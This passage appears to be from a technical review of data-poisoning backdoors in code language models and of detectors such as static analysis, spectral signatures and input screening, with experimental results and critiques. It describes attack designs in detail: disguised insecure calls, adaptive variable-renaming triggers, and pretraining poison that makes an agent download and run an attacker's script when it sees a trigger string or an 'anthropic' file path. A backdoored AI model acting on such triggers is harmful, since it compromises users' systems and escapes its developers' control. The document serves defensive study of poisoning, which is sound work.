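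### Screening the inputs to a trained model

Two related methods look for triggers in code submitted to a trained model rather than in the training data. They could help a developer who has only the finished model, but they have to check every input.

*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) presents OSeqL, which removes one line of the input at a time and records the model's confidence. If removing a line reverses the prediction and changes the confidence by an unusually large amount, OSeqL reports that line for a person to check. It found nearly all the single-line dead-code triggers in the tests, but it also flagged about 55% of clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection. In the C code used for defect detection, 39% of the false alarms were lines containing only a curly brace. Checking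 one input took several seconds.

*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masks each identifier and each statement in turn. In a poisoned input, masking the trigger should change the model's confidence far more than masking anything else, while in clean code the changes should be more evenly spread. CodePurify measures this spread using entropy and, when the entropy is low, replaces the most influential element with code that CodeBERT predicts for that position, which avoids breaking the program. Mu and colleagues tested 48 combinations of attack, poisoning rate, model and task. Compared with the best competing defence, CodePurify reduced average attack success by a further 40% on defect detection and clone detection, and by 12% on program repair.

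## Vulnerable code with no trigger, and poison that static analysis does not flag

A naturalness test works only if the same tokens recur across poisoned samples. Triggerless poison may contain none, but its vulnerable code is undisguised, so a static analyser can look for it directly. An attacker can evade the analyser by disguising the code, but the disguised samples may then be similar enough for a representation test to find them.

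Static analysis can detect bad code, but it misses attacks whose samples contain none that it recognises. Representation tests can detect a repeated mark, but plausible bad code without one produces much the same vectors as any other code. One study of triggerless poison and one of disguised poison show how large these weaknesses are in practice.

### Secure answers replaced by vulnerable ones

Improta fine-tuned three models on pairs of an English description and the Python code that implements it. Each poisoned pair kept its description, but its code did the same job with a security flaw. The flaws fell into three groups: untrusted input that reaches a sensitive operation, insecure settings, and poor protection of data. Improta extended an existing security benchmark with code from public sources, checked every sample by hand, and wrote a secure counterpart for each vulnerable one.

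Improta poisoned 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the 1,200 pairs in the training set. The three models are CodeT5+ and AST-T5, which each have over 200 million parameters, and CodeBERT with a decoder added so that it can write code.

Improta tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep, a static analyser that checks source code against patterns of risky code. The next table shows the recall of spectral signatures on each model and of Semgrep, which needs no model.

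| Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 28% | 8% | 58% |
| 10% | 5% | 21% | 8% | 61% |
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 6% | 61% |
| 20% | 2% | 25% | 12% | 62% |

Spectral signatures flagged about 10% of the samples in most runs. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about 10% of the poison, and the method did clearly better than that only with CodeT5+.

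Improta compares the detectors by F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. Each detector scored highest at a poisoning rate of 20%, with an F1 of 0.34 for spectral signatures, 0.40 for activation clustering and 0.70 for Semgrep. At that rate, flagging every sample would give a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.33, so by this measure spectral signatures at their best were hardly more useful than flagging everything.

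Activation clustering was also unstable. Improta tried four versions, combining two ways of compressing the vectors with two ways of grouping them. On CodeT5+ with no poison in the data, one version flagged 1% of the samples and another flagged 61%.

### Why the representations revealed so little

Improta computed spectral signatures from the encoder output, which had worked well for Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi on seq2seq. Their triggers were in the code that the encoder read. Improta's encoder reads only the description, which the attacker has not changed. A trained model computes the same encoder output for a description whether the training set paired it with secure or vulnerable code.

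In the covariance formula, the gap Δ between clean and poisoned samples is therefore only the difference between the descriptions the attacker chose and the rest. The chosen descriptions may have shared a trait, such as a focus on security-sensitive tasks, which could explain why CodeT5+ did better than chance. If so, the test would have picked out the same samples even if their answers had been secure.

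Vectors that depend on the answer contain more information, but perhaps only a little. A vulnerable program often differs from a secure one by a single call or setting, and the flaws in this dataset were too varied to shift the vectors in one common direction. Even perfectly separating vulnerable code from secure code would not distinguish planted flaws from accidental ones.

The failure is harder to interpret because a representation test can only find a difference that the model has learned. CodeBERT had barely learned to write code, scoring about 10 out of 100 for similarity to the reference programs, compared with 48 for CodeT5+ and 46 for AST-T5. Improta also reports no attack success rates, so it is unclear how well any of the models learned to write the vulnerable answers.

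### What Semgrep caught at a poisoning rate of 5%

At 5%, the dataset contained 60 poisoned samples and 1,140 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 35 | 25 |
| Clean | 80 | 1,060 |

Semgrep's recall was 35/60 (58%) and its precision was 35/115 (30%), which gives an F1 of 0.40. Its false positive rate was 80/1,140 (7.0%). Deleting everything it flagged would leave 1,085 samples, 25 of them poisoned, and lower the poisoning rate from 5% to 2.3%.

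At a 20% poisoning rate, Semgrep found 149 of the 240 poisoned samples and flagged 38 clean ones. Precision rose to 80%, but recall was only four percentage points higher than at 5%. Most of the improvement in F1 came from the higher poisoning rate.

The number of false alarms fell from 91 in the unpoisoned dataset to 38 when 20% of the samples were poisoned. If Semgrep's results for the unchanged samples stayed the same, the other 53 false alarms must have come from the 240 secure programs that the poison replaced. Semgrep would then have flagged 22% of those secure programs and 62% of their vulnerable counterparts, but only 4% of the other samples. Its rules apparently respond partly to the kind of task and not just to the flaw.

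These figures are rough, because with only 60 poisoned samples, chance alone could easily move recall by ten percentage points. Recall may also be lower in a real attack, because many of the flaws came from security benchmarks built around well-known categories, which Semgrep's rules also cover. Improta did not retrain the models after deleting the flagged samples.

### Static analysis as a filter for ordinary code

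Public code contains many accidental flaws, and removing them can improve a model even if nobody has attacked it. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran 686 Semgrep rules on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, an earlier version of the dataset described above. Most of the rules concerned security, and the rest covered matters such as correctness and maintainability. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, or about 220,000.

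The researchers fine-tuned one version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on all the data and another after removing the flagged functions and 37,000 more that contained syntax errors. Each version then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first version and 2.16% of those from the second, and the two versions wrote correct code about equally often.

This result is more encouraging for clean-and-retrain than most of the results on outlier tests. Deleting a twentieth of the data did no visible harm, presumably because the faulty functions contained little that the model could not learn from the rest of the data. But Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the output, so a flaw that matches none of Semgrep's rules would have stayed in the training data and gone unnoticed in the generated code.

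Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a similar experiment with Bandit, a static analyser for Python. Bandit flagged 6,965 of 113,811 functions, about 6%, including an unknown number of false alarms. They then trained one version of CodeT5 on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones. The comparison is weak evidence because it used only five prompts, and most of the answers were too broken to judge their security.

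These studies also suggest how a static filter would perform against rare poison. Suppose that 0.025% of the 4.4 million functions were poisoned, or 1,100, and that Semgrep caught 60% of them, as it did in Improta's tests. It would flag some 220,000 functions, of which 660 would be poisoned, a precision of about 0.3%. A developer could not use the list to recognise an attack, but could still delete everything on it and lose only about 5% of the functions. The other 440 poisoned functions would stay in the training set.

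### Poison with no recognisable insecure call

Researchers have designed attacks to get past static analysis. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Manoel and colleagues, 2023) showed that material planted in comments and documentation, which static analysers generally ignore, can teach a model to suggest insecure code. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented CodeBreaker, in which a language model rewrites vulnerable code so that analysers no longer flag it.

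Yan and colleagues also tried the two outlier detectors on 20 poisoned samples and 20 clean ones. Activation clustering did no better than chance, flagging 85% of each group, and spectral signatures flagged 70% of the poisoned samples and 80% of the clean ones. The test was tiny and unusually hard, since each clean sample in the attack's data differs from a poisoned one only in the trigger and the vulnerable code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) has since reused CodeBreaker's data to test a defence that scans the finished model instead of the training set.

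The fullest detection results for disguised poison come from a study by Rubel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, released in October 2024 and revised in August 2025. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of code-completion models, on about 3 GB of Python code, and poisoned 2% of it in most experiments. In most of their attacks, the trigger is a comment that the victims' files already contain, such as a licence notice. The poisoned samples contain most of that comment and a garbled version of an insecure call, in which an unrelated word replaces the one that would reveal the call as insecure. The model learns to restore the replaced word when it completes code in a victim's file.

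The attacks worked much better for some flaws than for others. In one attack, which promoted a call that can expose files outside the intended folder, the smallest model generated the insecure call in 66% of its completions with the trigger and 5% without it. An attack that promoted cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run code in a visitor's browser, hardly worked on any model. None of the poisoned models was noticeably worse at ordinary completion.

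To test static analysis, Rubel and colleagues prepared 3,200 files for each of seven flaws, and 2,800 of each set were poisoned. They added their own Semgrep rules for five of the flaws to improve detection. When the poisoned files contained the insecure call undisguised, Semgrep flagged at least 2,320 files for each of six flaws and 1,120 for the seventh.

With the disguise, Semgrep flagged no files for five flaws and 80 for each of the other two. In both cases, the 80 files were copies of one ordinary file that had matched a rule before the researchers altered it, so none of the alarms was due to the poison.

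A stricter tool that compared every call with the library's real contents might do better, because some of the garbled calls name functions or settings that do not exist. Python does not look up such names until the line runs. The tool might also flag a lot of ordinary code that uses old or private libraries. Rubel and colleagues did not test such a tool, and they expect that attackers could adapt the method to languages with stricter checks.

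Reformatting the code is unlikely to help, because it changes the layout but leaves the planted statements in place. Xiao and colleagues ran an automatic formatter over datasets containing FunPoison, and the fine-tuned models still did worse than the original model.

### Spectral signatures on the disguised samples

Spectral signatures did much better than Semgrep. Rubel and colleagues took the smallest CodeGen model's last hidden layer and averaged its vectors over all the tokens in a file. If a file was too long for the model, they scored it in pieces and kept the highest score.

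They tested three kinds of attack. In an identity-map attack, the same word appears in the comment and in the garbled call. In a directional-map attack, the two words differ but have a consistent relation. In a prompt-indexing attack, numbers in a comment point to words elsewhere in the file. The table shows how much of the data a defender would have to delete to catch a given share of the poison.

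| Attack | Flaw | Recall when deleting 2% | Deleted for 80% recall | Deleted for 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-map | Exposed files | 56.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Identity-map | Weak password hashing | 60.6% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Identity-map | Database injection | 61.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Directional-map | Exposed files | 58.1% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Directional-map | Weak password hashing | 63.8% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
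| Directional-map | Unsafe loading of data | 62.4% | 2.6% | 85.5% |
| Directional-map | Weak encryption mode | 62.7% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Directional-map | Unchecked certificates | 65.6% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Directional-map | Cross-site scripting | 59.4% | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Prompt-indexing | Any | 31.4% | 67.1% | 99.99% |

The published precision figures imply that about 2.5% of the samples in these tests were poisoned. A defender who deleted 2% of the data could therefore remove at most 80% of the poison, even with a perfect ranking, so a recall of around 60% is a strong result.

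In the first nine settings, catching 80% of the poison meant deleting at most about 1.3% of the clean samples. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found false positive rates of 17.8% or higher for both outlier detectors on completion models.

Catching the remaining fifth sometimes required deleting far more data. In the attack that promoted unsafe data loading, 80% recall required deleting 2.6% of the training data, while 100% recall required deleting 85.5%, because at least one poisoned sample had a very ordinary score.

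Using up to ten singular vectors instead of one changed recall at a 2% deletion rate by at most about two percentage points, usually for the worse. The prompt-indexing attack was a partial exception. With ten vectors, the defender would have to delete 59% of the data to reach 80% recall, down from 67% with one vector, which is still impractical.

Rubel and colleagues do not report retraining any model after deleting the flagged samples, but their results at lower poisoning rates give some idea of what retraining might do. The next table shows how often the smallest model generated the insecure code when the identity-map trigger was present.

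| Poisoning rate | Exposed files | Weak password hashing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 68% |
| 1% | 64% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 13% | 32% |

At 0.2%, the trigger made almost no difference for exposed files, since the model wrote the insecure call 12% of the time without it. The trigger still mattered a lot for password hashing, because the rate without it was only 1%.

Deleting 2% of the data would leave roughly 1% poison, and at that rate both attacks were almost as strong as before. A detector with 80% recall would leave about 0.5%, which is between the rates the researchers tested. The comparison is imperfect because the samples a detector misses are not a random selection.

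### The detector was finding copies

Rubel and colleagues then examined individual samples to see why spectral signatures worked. The unaltered originals scored about as high as their poisoned copies, and some harmless files that contained the trigger scored very low. The detector therefore did not seem to be responding to the trigger or the garbled call.

In most experiments the poison was also repetitive, because the researchers made about 210 slightly altered copies of each of 40 ordinary files. They suspected that spectral signatures were only detecting these near-duplicates, so they built a new dataset by placing the relevant functions in thousands of different files.

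On this dataset, deleting the highest-scoring 2% of samples removed about 1.6% of the poison, slightly less than random deletion would. The defender would have had to delete 86% of the data to remove 80% of the poison.

The prompt-indexing result fits the same explanation. That attack used a similar amount of poison but spread it over 120 originals with about 70 copies each, and it was much harder to detect. The researchers caution that they tested only the last hidden layer and that another representation might work better. But a defender could not easily choose the best one without knowing the form of the attack.

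If duplication makes the poison detectable, a developer can remove the copies without training a model first. A filter that recognised every copy of a file would cut the poison from some 8,400 samples to about 40. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of filter, which The Stack v3 already uses, could also catch CodeBreaker's samples.

But the attacks do not depend on copies. Rubel and colleagues repeated six of them on the smallest model, using varied files and the same poisoning rate. The table shows the share of completions that contained the insecure code when the trigger was present.

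| Attack | Flaw | With near-copies | Without near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-map | Exposed files | 66% | 64% |
| Identity-map | Weak password hashing | 68% | 54% |
| Directional-map | Exposed files | 64% | 46% |
| Directional-map | Unsafe loading of data | 41% | 22% |
| Directional-map | Weak encryption mode | 57% | 57% |
| Directional-map | Unchecked certificates | 17% | 7% |

Most of the attacks became weaker, but four still succeeded about half the time or more. Placing functions in unrelated files also produced odd combinations of code, which may explain some of the decline. Removing near-copies would therefore stop a careless attacker and make a careful one do more work.

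### Measuring surprise in whole files

The garbled calls contain out-of-place words, so the poisoned files might be hard for a language model to predict. Rubel and colleagues tested this with perplexity, the measure that ONION uses. They scored each file with a clean CodeGen model and deleted the 2% with the highest perplexity, which caught at most 3.2% of the poison. Catching 80% would have required deleting 48% to 73% of the data. A file contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a few strange ones barely change its perplexity.

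They also tried the reverse, using the poisoned model to flag the files that were easiest for it to predict. A model trained on 210 versions of a file should have partly memorised it. Outside the prompt-indexing attack, deleting 2% of the data this way removed 47% to 60% of the poison, nearly as much as spectral signatures did. Without near-copies, recall fell to 1%, so this test was also detecting the copies.

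A third score was based on how often a single surprising token came directly after a predictable one, which is the pattern that a replaced word leaves in a memorised comment. Catching 80% of the poison this way would have required deleting at least about 60% of the data. Rubel and colleagues did not test KillBadCode, but it would have little evidence to add up across samples, because the replacement words change from one sample to the next.

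A developer could combine the less demanding filters by running a static analyser and removing near-copies before training. That would catch many familiar flaws and most mass-copied poison, but it would leave disguised poison in varied files. None of the data filters that Rubel and colleagues tried on such files worked. In their study, only fine-pruning, a repair to the trained model, greatly weakened the attacks. A trigger can also be a matter of style instead of a fixed comment, as in *Poison with Style* (2026).

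## Retraining after removal: 252 settings compared

Most tests of detectors on code measure only how many poisoned samples the detector catches. Le and colleagues also retrained a model after each of 252 cleaning runs, all using spectral signatures, and checked whether the attack still worked. Recall was a poor predictor of whether it did. Their study, released in October 2025 and revised a year later, includes a trigger designed to evade detection.

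### AFRAIDOOR: different names in every function

That trigger comes from AFRAIDOOR, the attack introduced in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*. It renames a function's local variables, using new names that depend on both the program and the answer the attacker wants. The changes are spread over the whole function, so the poisoned samples share no single piece of text.

AFRAIDOOR was tested on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART, another pretrained code model, with 5% of the training samples poisoned. On code summarisation without a defence, it succeeded 94–99% of the time, while the fixed and grammar triggers always succeeded. The inputs on which AFRAIDOOR failed averaged 50 tokens, compared with 77 for the others, probably because short functions have fewer names to change.

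In return, the adaptive trigger was much harder to find. When spectral signatures deleted as many samples as the attacker had planted, they caught an average of 1.4% of the adaptive poison on summarisation, compared with about 95% for each of the other two triggers. The developers also asked three experienced Python programmers to pick out the poisoned functions from 375 for each trigger. The programmers found all the fixed triggers and 89% of the grammar triggers, but only 4% of the adaptive ones. One participant noticed a repeated exception statement and found the remaining copies with a text search, which does not work when every function has different names.

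### What attack success under defence measures

To test the attacks after cleaning, AFRAIDOOR's developers used attack success rate under defence, or ASR-D. The defender uses the detector twice: once to clean the training data before retraining, and again to screen the inputs to the retrained model. An attack counts as successful only if the input gets past the screen and the model then gives the attacker's answer:

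ASR-D = (triggered inputs that pass the screen and succeed) / (all triggered inputs)

On CodeBERT summarisation, ASR-D was 96% for the adaptive trigger, 8% for the fixed one and 10% for the grammar one. The screen alone could have produced the two low figures, so they are not strong evidence that retraining removed the two simpler backdoors. If a retrained model's backdoor still worked perfectly and the screen stopped 92 of 100 triggered inputs, the other eight would succeed and ASR-D would be 8%.

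The results for method names suggest that this is roughly what happened. At a 5% poisoning rate, the detector missed 12.76% of the fixed-trigger samples. The ASR-D for that trigger was also 12.76% on CodeBERT and CodeT5, and 12.62% on PLBART. If the detector missed the same share of test inputs, the backdoor still worked on practically all the inputs it missed. The figures for the grammar trigger are close but do not match. With about 13% of the poison left, some 1,900 poisoned samples would have remained in the training set of 300,000, so it would not be surprising if the backdoor survived.

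Le and colleagues also use ASR-D. In the revised version of their study, the formula divides by the number of triggered inputs that remain after screening instead of by the number of all triggered inputs. The main results did not change, so it is unclear which formula produced them. Under either formula, a score of 0% does not show how the retrained model would respond to the inputs that the screen removed. A developer who cleans the training data but does not screen users' requests could still have a model with a working backdoor.

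### The usual setting against the best of 28

Le and colleagues trained models to summarise the Python functions in CodeSearchNet. Every poisoned function had the same false one-sentence summary, which described it as loading something safely from disk. They combined the three triggers with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which gives nine scenarios, and cleaned each in 28 ways. These combine seven numbers of singular vectors (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 and 50), vectors from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and deletion of 10% or 15% of the data.

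The table shows ASR-D for the best setting in each scenario and for the setting that earlier studies of code usually used. The usual setting scores samples along ten directions and removes a share of the samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate, the multiple that Tran and colleagues chose for images.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
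| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammar | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine scenarios, and that the best setting lowered ASR-D by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. The published figures show an improvement in only five. In the sixth, the adaptive trigger at 1%, the two settings tie at 0%, and the average includes this as an improvement of zero.

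The largest gain came against the grammar trigger at 5%, where the usual setting left the attack fully effective but the best one almost stopped it. At 10%, however, none of the 28 settings made much difference against the same trigger.

The best setting has an advantage because the researchers chose it after seeing all the results. Some of its lead may be luck, since they report one result for each setting and do not mention repeated runs. The amount of data the usual setting deleted is also unclear. One and a half times the poisoning rate is 1.5%, 7.5% or 15%, but only 15% is among the deletion shares they tested. If the usual setting deleted 7.5% at a poisoning rate of 5% and the best one deleted 15%, some of the improvement came from deleting twice as much.

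The number of test inputs may have been small too. The fixed-trigger results of 28.07%, 42.11% and 98.25% match 16, 24 and 56 successes out of 57. If there were only 57 inputs, the true success rate behind the 28.07% result could plausibly be from 18% to 41%. A sample of that size would be enough to distinguish 28% from 98%, but not from 42%.

As in other experiments with pretrained models, performance on clean data barely changed. With the best settings, the BLEU score fell by at most about one point, even though every run discarded a large amount of clean code.

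### More directions for rare poison

The best number of singular vectors depended on the poisoning rate. The next table gives average ASR-D with 95% confidence intervals.

| Singular vectors | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 90.1% ± 7.9 |
| 10 to 50 | 10.8% ± 6.8 | 82.2% ± 10.4 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

At the 1% rate, most runs failed with fewer than ten vectors and succeeded with ten or more. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer vectors work better at the two higher rates, but the evidence is weak because the intervals overlap so much.

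The covariance example from the image tests shows why a detector needs more directions when poison is rare. The total variance along the gap between the clean and poisoned means was 1.99 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 5.75 at 5%. Suppose the clean data also has six directions with variances between 2 and 5. At 1%, the direction of the gap then ranks seventh by variance, so a detector that uses ten directions includes it but one that uses three does not. At 5%, the gap ranks first, and one direction is enough.

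Extra directions then only add noise. With one direction at 5%, the average squared score is about 91 for a poisoned sample and 1.25 for a clean one. If we use 50 directions, and the six large variances average 3.5 while the other 43 are 1, the 49 extra directions add 64 to the average score of every sample. The averages become 155 and 65, and a clean function that is unusual in several respects can easily outrank a poisoned one.

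Hayase and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in SPECTRE. Projecting the data onto too few directions can leave out the one that separates poisoned samples from clean ones, while projecting onto too many can include directions in which clean samples have extreme values that distort the estimate. In one of their tests, the defence failed completely with 60 directions.

Besides the number of directions, the columns of the table differ in how many samples are deleted for each poisoned one. At a 1% poisoning rate, deleting 10% or 15% of the data removes at least ten times as many samples as the attacker planted, so a poisoned sample does not need a very high score to be deleted. At a 10% rate, deleting 10% removes all the poison only if every poisoned sample scores higher than every clean one. Part of the success at 1% therefore comes from deleting many more samples than were poisoned. Across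 all scenarios, deleting 15% instead of 10% lowered the average ASR-D from 78% to 67%.

### Recall and the clean share of what remains

Retraining after every run is expensive, so researchers often choose a setting by its recall. Le and colleagues propose another measure, negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of the remaining samples that are clean. If ε is the poisoning rate and d the share of the data deleted, then

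NPV = 1 − ε(1 − recall) / (1 − d)

If a dataset has 100,000 samples, 5,000 of them poisoned, and the defender deletes 15,000, the remaining 85,000 contain whatever poison the detector missed. The next table applies the NPVs that Le and colleagues report for the best settings at a 5% poisoning rate to a dataset of this size.

| Trigger | NPV | Poisoned samples left | Recall | Clean samples deleted | ASR-D |
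|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.83% | about 145 | 97.1% | about 10,145 | 28.07% |
| Grammar | 99.69% | about 264 | 94.7% | about 10,264 | 4.29% |
| Adaptive | 99.67% | about 280 | 94.4% | about 10,280 | 0% |

In this study, as in the CoProtector study, the false positive rate is the share of deleted samples that were clean. In the first row, the detector deletes 15,000 samples, of which 10,145 are clean, so the rate is 67.6%. The usual false positive rate, the share of clean samples that were deleted, is 10.7% (10,145 of 95,000).

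Le and colleagues compared the measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the runs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The next table shows how well recall and NPV predicted the attack's failure.

| Runs compared | Recall | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 1% poison | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5% poison | −0.05 | 0.57 |
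| 10% poison | 0.01 | 0.57 |

Across all the runs, recall was only weakly related to the outcome, and NPV predicted it much better. One reason is that recall doesn't reflect how much poison there was to begin with. Suppose a defender deletes 15,000 of 100,000 samples. If 1,000 were poisoned and the detector catches none, recall is 0%. If 10,000 were poisoned and it catches 9,000, recall is 90%. In both cases the defender retrains the model on 85,000 samples, of which 1,000 are poisoned, so NPV is 98.8%.

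The study's false positive rate had a correlation of only 0.17. It also depends heavily on the poisoning rate. With 1% poison, even a detector that catches every poisoned sample would have a false positive rate of 90% if it deleted 10% of the data, because 90% of the deleted samples would be clean. Yet many of the attacks with 1% poison failed.

The advantage of NPV at a single poisoning rate is harder to explain. The formula implies that when the poisoning rate and the deletion share are both fixed, ranking runs by recall or by NPV gives the same order. Within each of the last three rows, the two rankings can differ only on pairs of runs in which one deleted 10% of the data and the other 15%, and only when the two recalls are close. A gap as large as the one between −0.05 and 0.57 would require many such pairs. There could be that many if most of the runs did little better than random deletion,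 which raises recall as it removes more data but leaves NPV unchanged. Le and colleagues do not discuss the point.

### Why fewer survivors can do more harm

NPV does not reliably predict individual cases either. At 5%, the fixed trigger left the cleanest dataset of the three, with about 145 poisoned samples per 100,000, but also the most effective attack, with an ASR-D of 28%. The adaptive trigger left about twice as many poisoned samples, but its ASR-D was zero. In the 2020 Java experiments on method names, roughly equal numbers of surviving samples also gave very different results.

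The likely reason is that the surviving fixed triggers are identical, so the model trains on the same piece of dead code 145 times, always with the same summary. Adaptive samples contain different names in different places, so the model has to learn a subtler pattern that connects them, and 280 examples may be too few. Le and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that it is harder to poison a model with the adaptive trigger once little of it remains. But the screening of test inputs may also have contributed to the zero.

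This reverses the ranking that AFRAIDOOR's developers found at the same poisoning rate, where the adaptive trigger was by far the most resistant to the defence. The results are compatible because the detector in the first study left most of the adaptive poison in the training data. In summarisation, it caught at most 21% of the poisoned samples, even when it deleted one and a half times as many samples as had been poisoned. The best setting in the second study caught about 94%, but it deleted at least twice as much data, and Le and colleagues could choose among more directions and two sets of vectors. An adaptive trigger therefore seems harder to detect with some settings, but it also seems to need more surviving samples to work.

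Le and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer code model with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing ten singular vectors with fifty when 1% of the training data was poisoned. This test is another reason to be cautious about counting the poisoned examples that survive removal.

| Trigger | NPV, 10 vectors | ASR-D, 10 vectors | NPV, 50 vectors | ASR-D, 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
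| Adaptive | 99.9555% | 25% | 99.9557% | 12.5% |
| Grammar | 99.9568% | 100% | 99.9568% | 50% |
| Fixed | 99.9076% | 100% | 99.9176% | 100% |

For the grammar trigger, ASR-D halved although NPV was the same to four decimal places. In a dataset of 100,000 samples, fewer than 40 poisoned ones would have remained, well below the 250 documents that were enough to backdoor a large language model. But every ASR-D in this test is a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that the final count included very few triggered inputs. If there were only eight for the adaptive trigger, the improvement from 25% to 12.5% came from a single input.

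### Choosing a setting without knowing the attack

A defender would have to know the poisoning rate to choose the number of singular vectors, and would have to know the trigger to choose which model supplies the representations. On average, CodeBERT's representations worked better against the fixed and grammar triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against the adaptive trigger, but the confidence intervals overlap for all three triggers.

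These averages are also hard to reconcile with others in the study. The study reports that cleaning with CodeT5's vectors left the fixed trigger at an ASR-D of exactly 100%, with no variation. If that included the runs with 1% poison and ten or more directions, those runs alone would raise the average over both models and all three triggers to at least 16.7%, but the reported average is 10.8%. Either the two sets of averages cover different runs, or one of them is wrong.

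The two models also missed different functions. The adaptive samples that escaped detection were longer on average than the detected ones with CodeBERT's vectors, but shorter with CodeT5's. At a 10% poisoning rate, for instance, missed functions averaged 118 tokens and detected ones 91 with CodeBERT, compared with 41 and 120 with CodeT5. Length and complexity apparently affect the outlier score enough to hide some triggers, but the direction of the effect depends on the model. Le and colleagues therefore call for representations designed to highlight possible triggers in code.

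Even a defender with the resources to retrain 28 times, once for each setting, could not tell which setting worked best, because measuring attack success requires inputs that contain the trigger, which the defender does not have. Calculating NPV doesn't require retraining, but it does require knowing which of the remaining samples are poisoned. Researchers can use it to compare settings on attacks they planted themselves. A defender could do the same with simulated attacks, but the setting that works best against those may fail against the real one.

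Le and colleagues suggest estimating the poisoning rate from a model's test score. If the test set comes from the same poisoned source as the training data, a model with a backdoor will reproduce the attacker's summary on the poisoned test samples and get full marks for them. A model that scores 17.5 BLEU on ordinary functions and 100 on poisoned ones would average about 26 if 10% of the test set were poisoned, which is suspiciously far above published results. At 1%, it would average 18.3, which looks like ordinary variation. When there is no such jump, they advise assuming the rate is low and using many singular vectors.

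This method needs a comparable published score and a test set that the attacker has also poisoned. It works best when the attacker's answer is always the same, as in this study, because the model can then reproduce it word for word. An answer that varies with the input would raise the test score less, even at a high poisoning rate.

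## Cleaning only the last training stage: backdoors planted in pretraining

In the retraining experiments described so far, the researchers could repeat the training stage that was poisoned. They either trained a small model from scratch or fine-tuned a pretrained model that they assumed was clean. But many developers build on a large model that someone else pretrained, and they can clean and repeat only the fine-tuning. If a backdoor came from the pretraining data, their fine-tuning set contains no poisoned examples to delete.

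### The cost of starting again

The October 2026 study *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu and colleagues, gives an idea of how much training a full retrain requires. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of filtered web text each, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family. They then post-trained each model to act as an agent that carries out requests by writing shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 example answers, preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks whose solutions a program can check.

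The next table converts their timings into chip-hours on the H200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia.

| Model | Pretraining | All post-training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 422 | 67 | 6 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 710 | 73 | 10 |
| 4 billion parameters | 1,728 | 101 | 17 |

A developer who suspects the fine-tuning data of the largest model can redo the fine-tuning in about 100 chip-hours, but redoing the pretraining would take 18 times as many. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. Repeating that run on the same chips would take about 14,600 chip-hours, and commercial models are larger, so retraining them would take even more.

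Developers often publish a model's weights without its pretraining data, so anyone who downloads the model can't clean that data, even if they can afford to retrain it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is unlikely to help the original developer either. If 500,000 poisoned documents are spread randomly through the corpus, about 5,000 of them will appear in the first 1% of training.

### A backdoor that clean post-training left in place

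The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study can add documents to the pretraining corpus but controls nothing after that. The planted behaviour is to produce a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the script stays on that server, the attacker can change what it does long after the model is deployed.

The researchers tested two triggers. One is a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other is any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker would not need to plant anything there.

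They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations are mock conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations are ordinary technical documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that state the rule as a fact. At the main poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, they used about 500,000 declarations.

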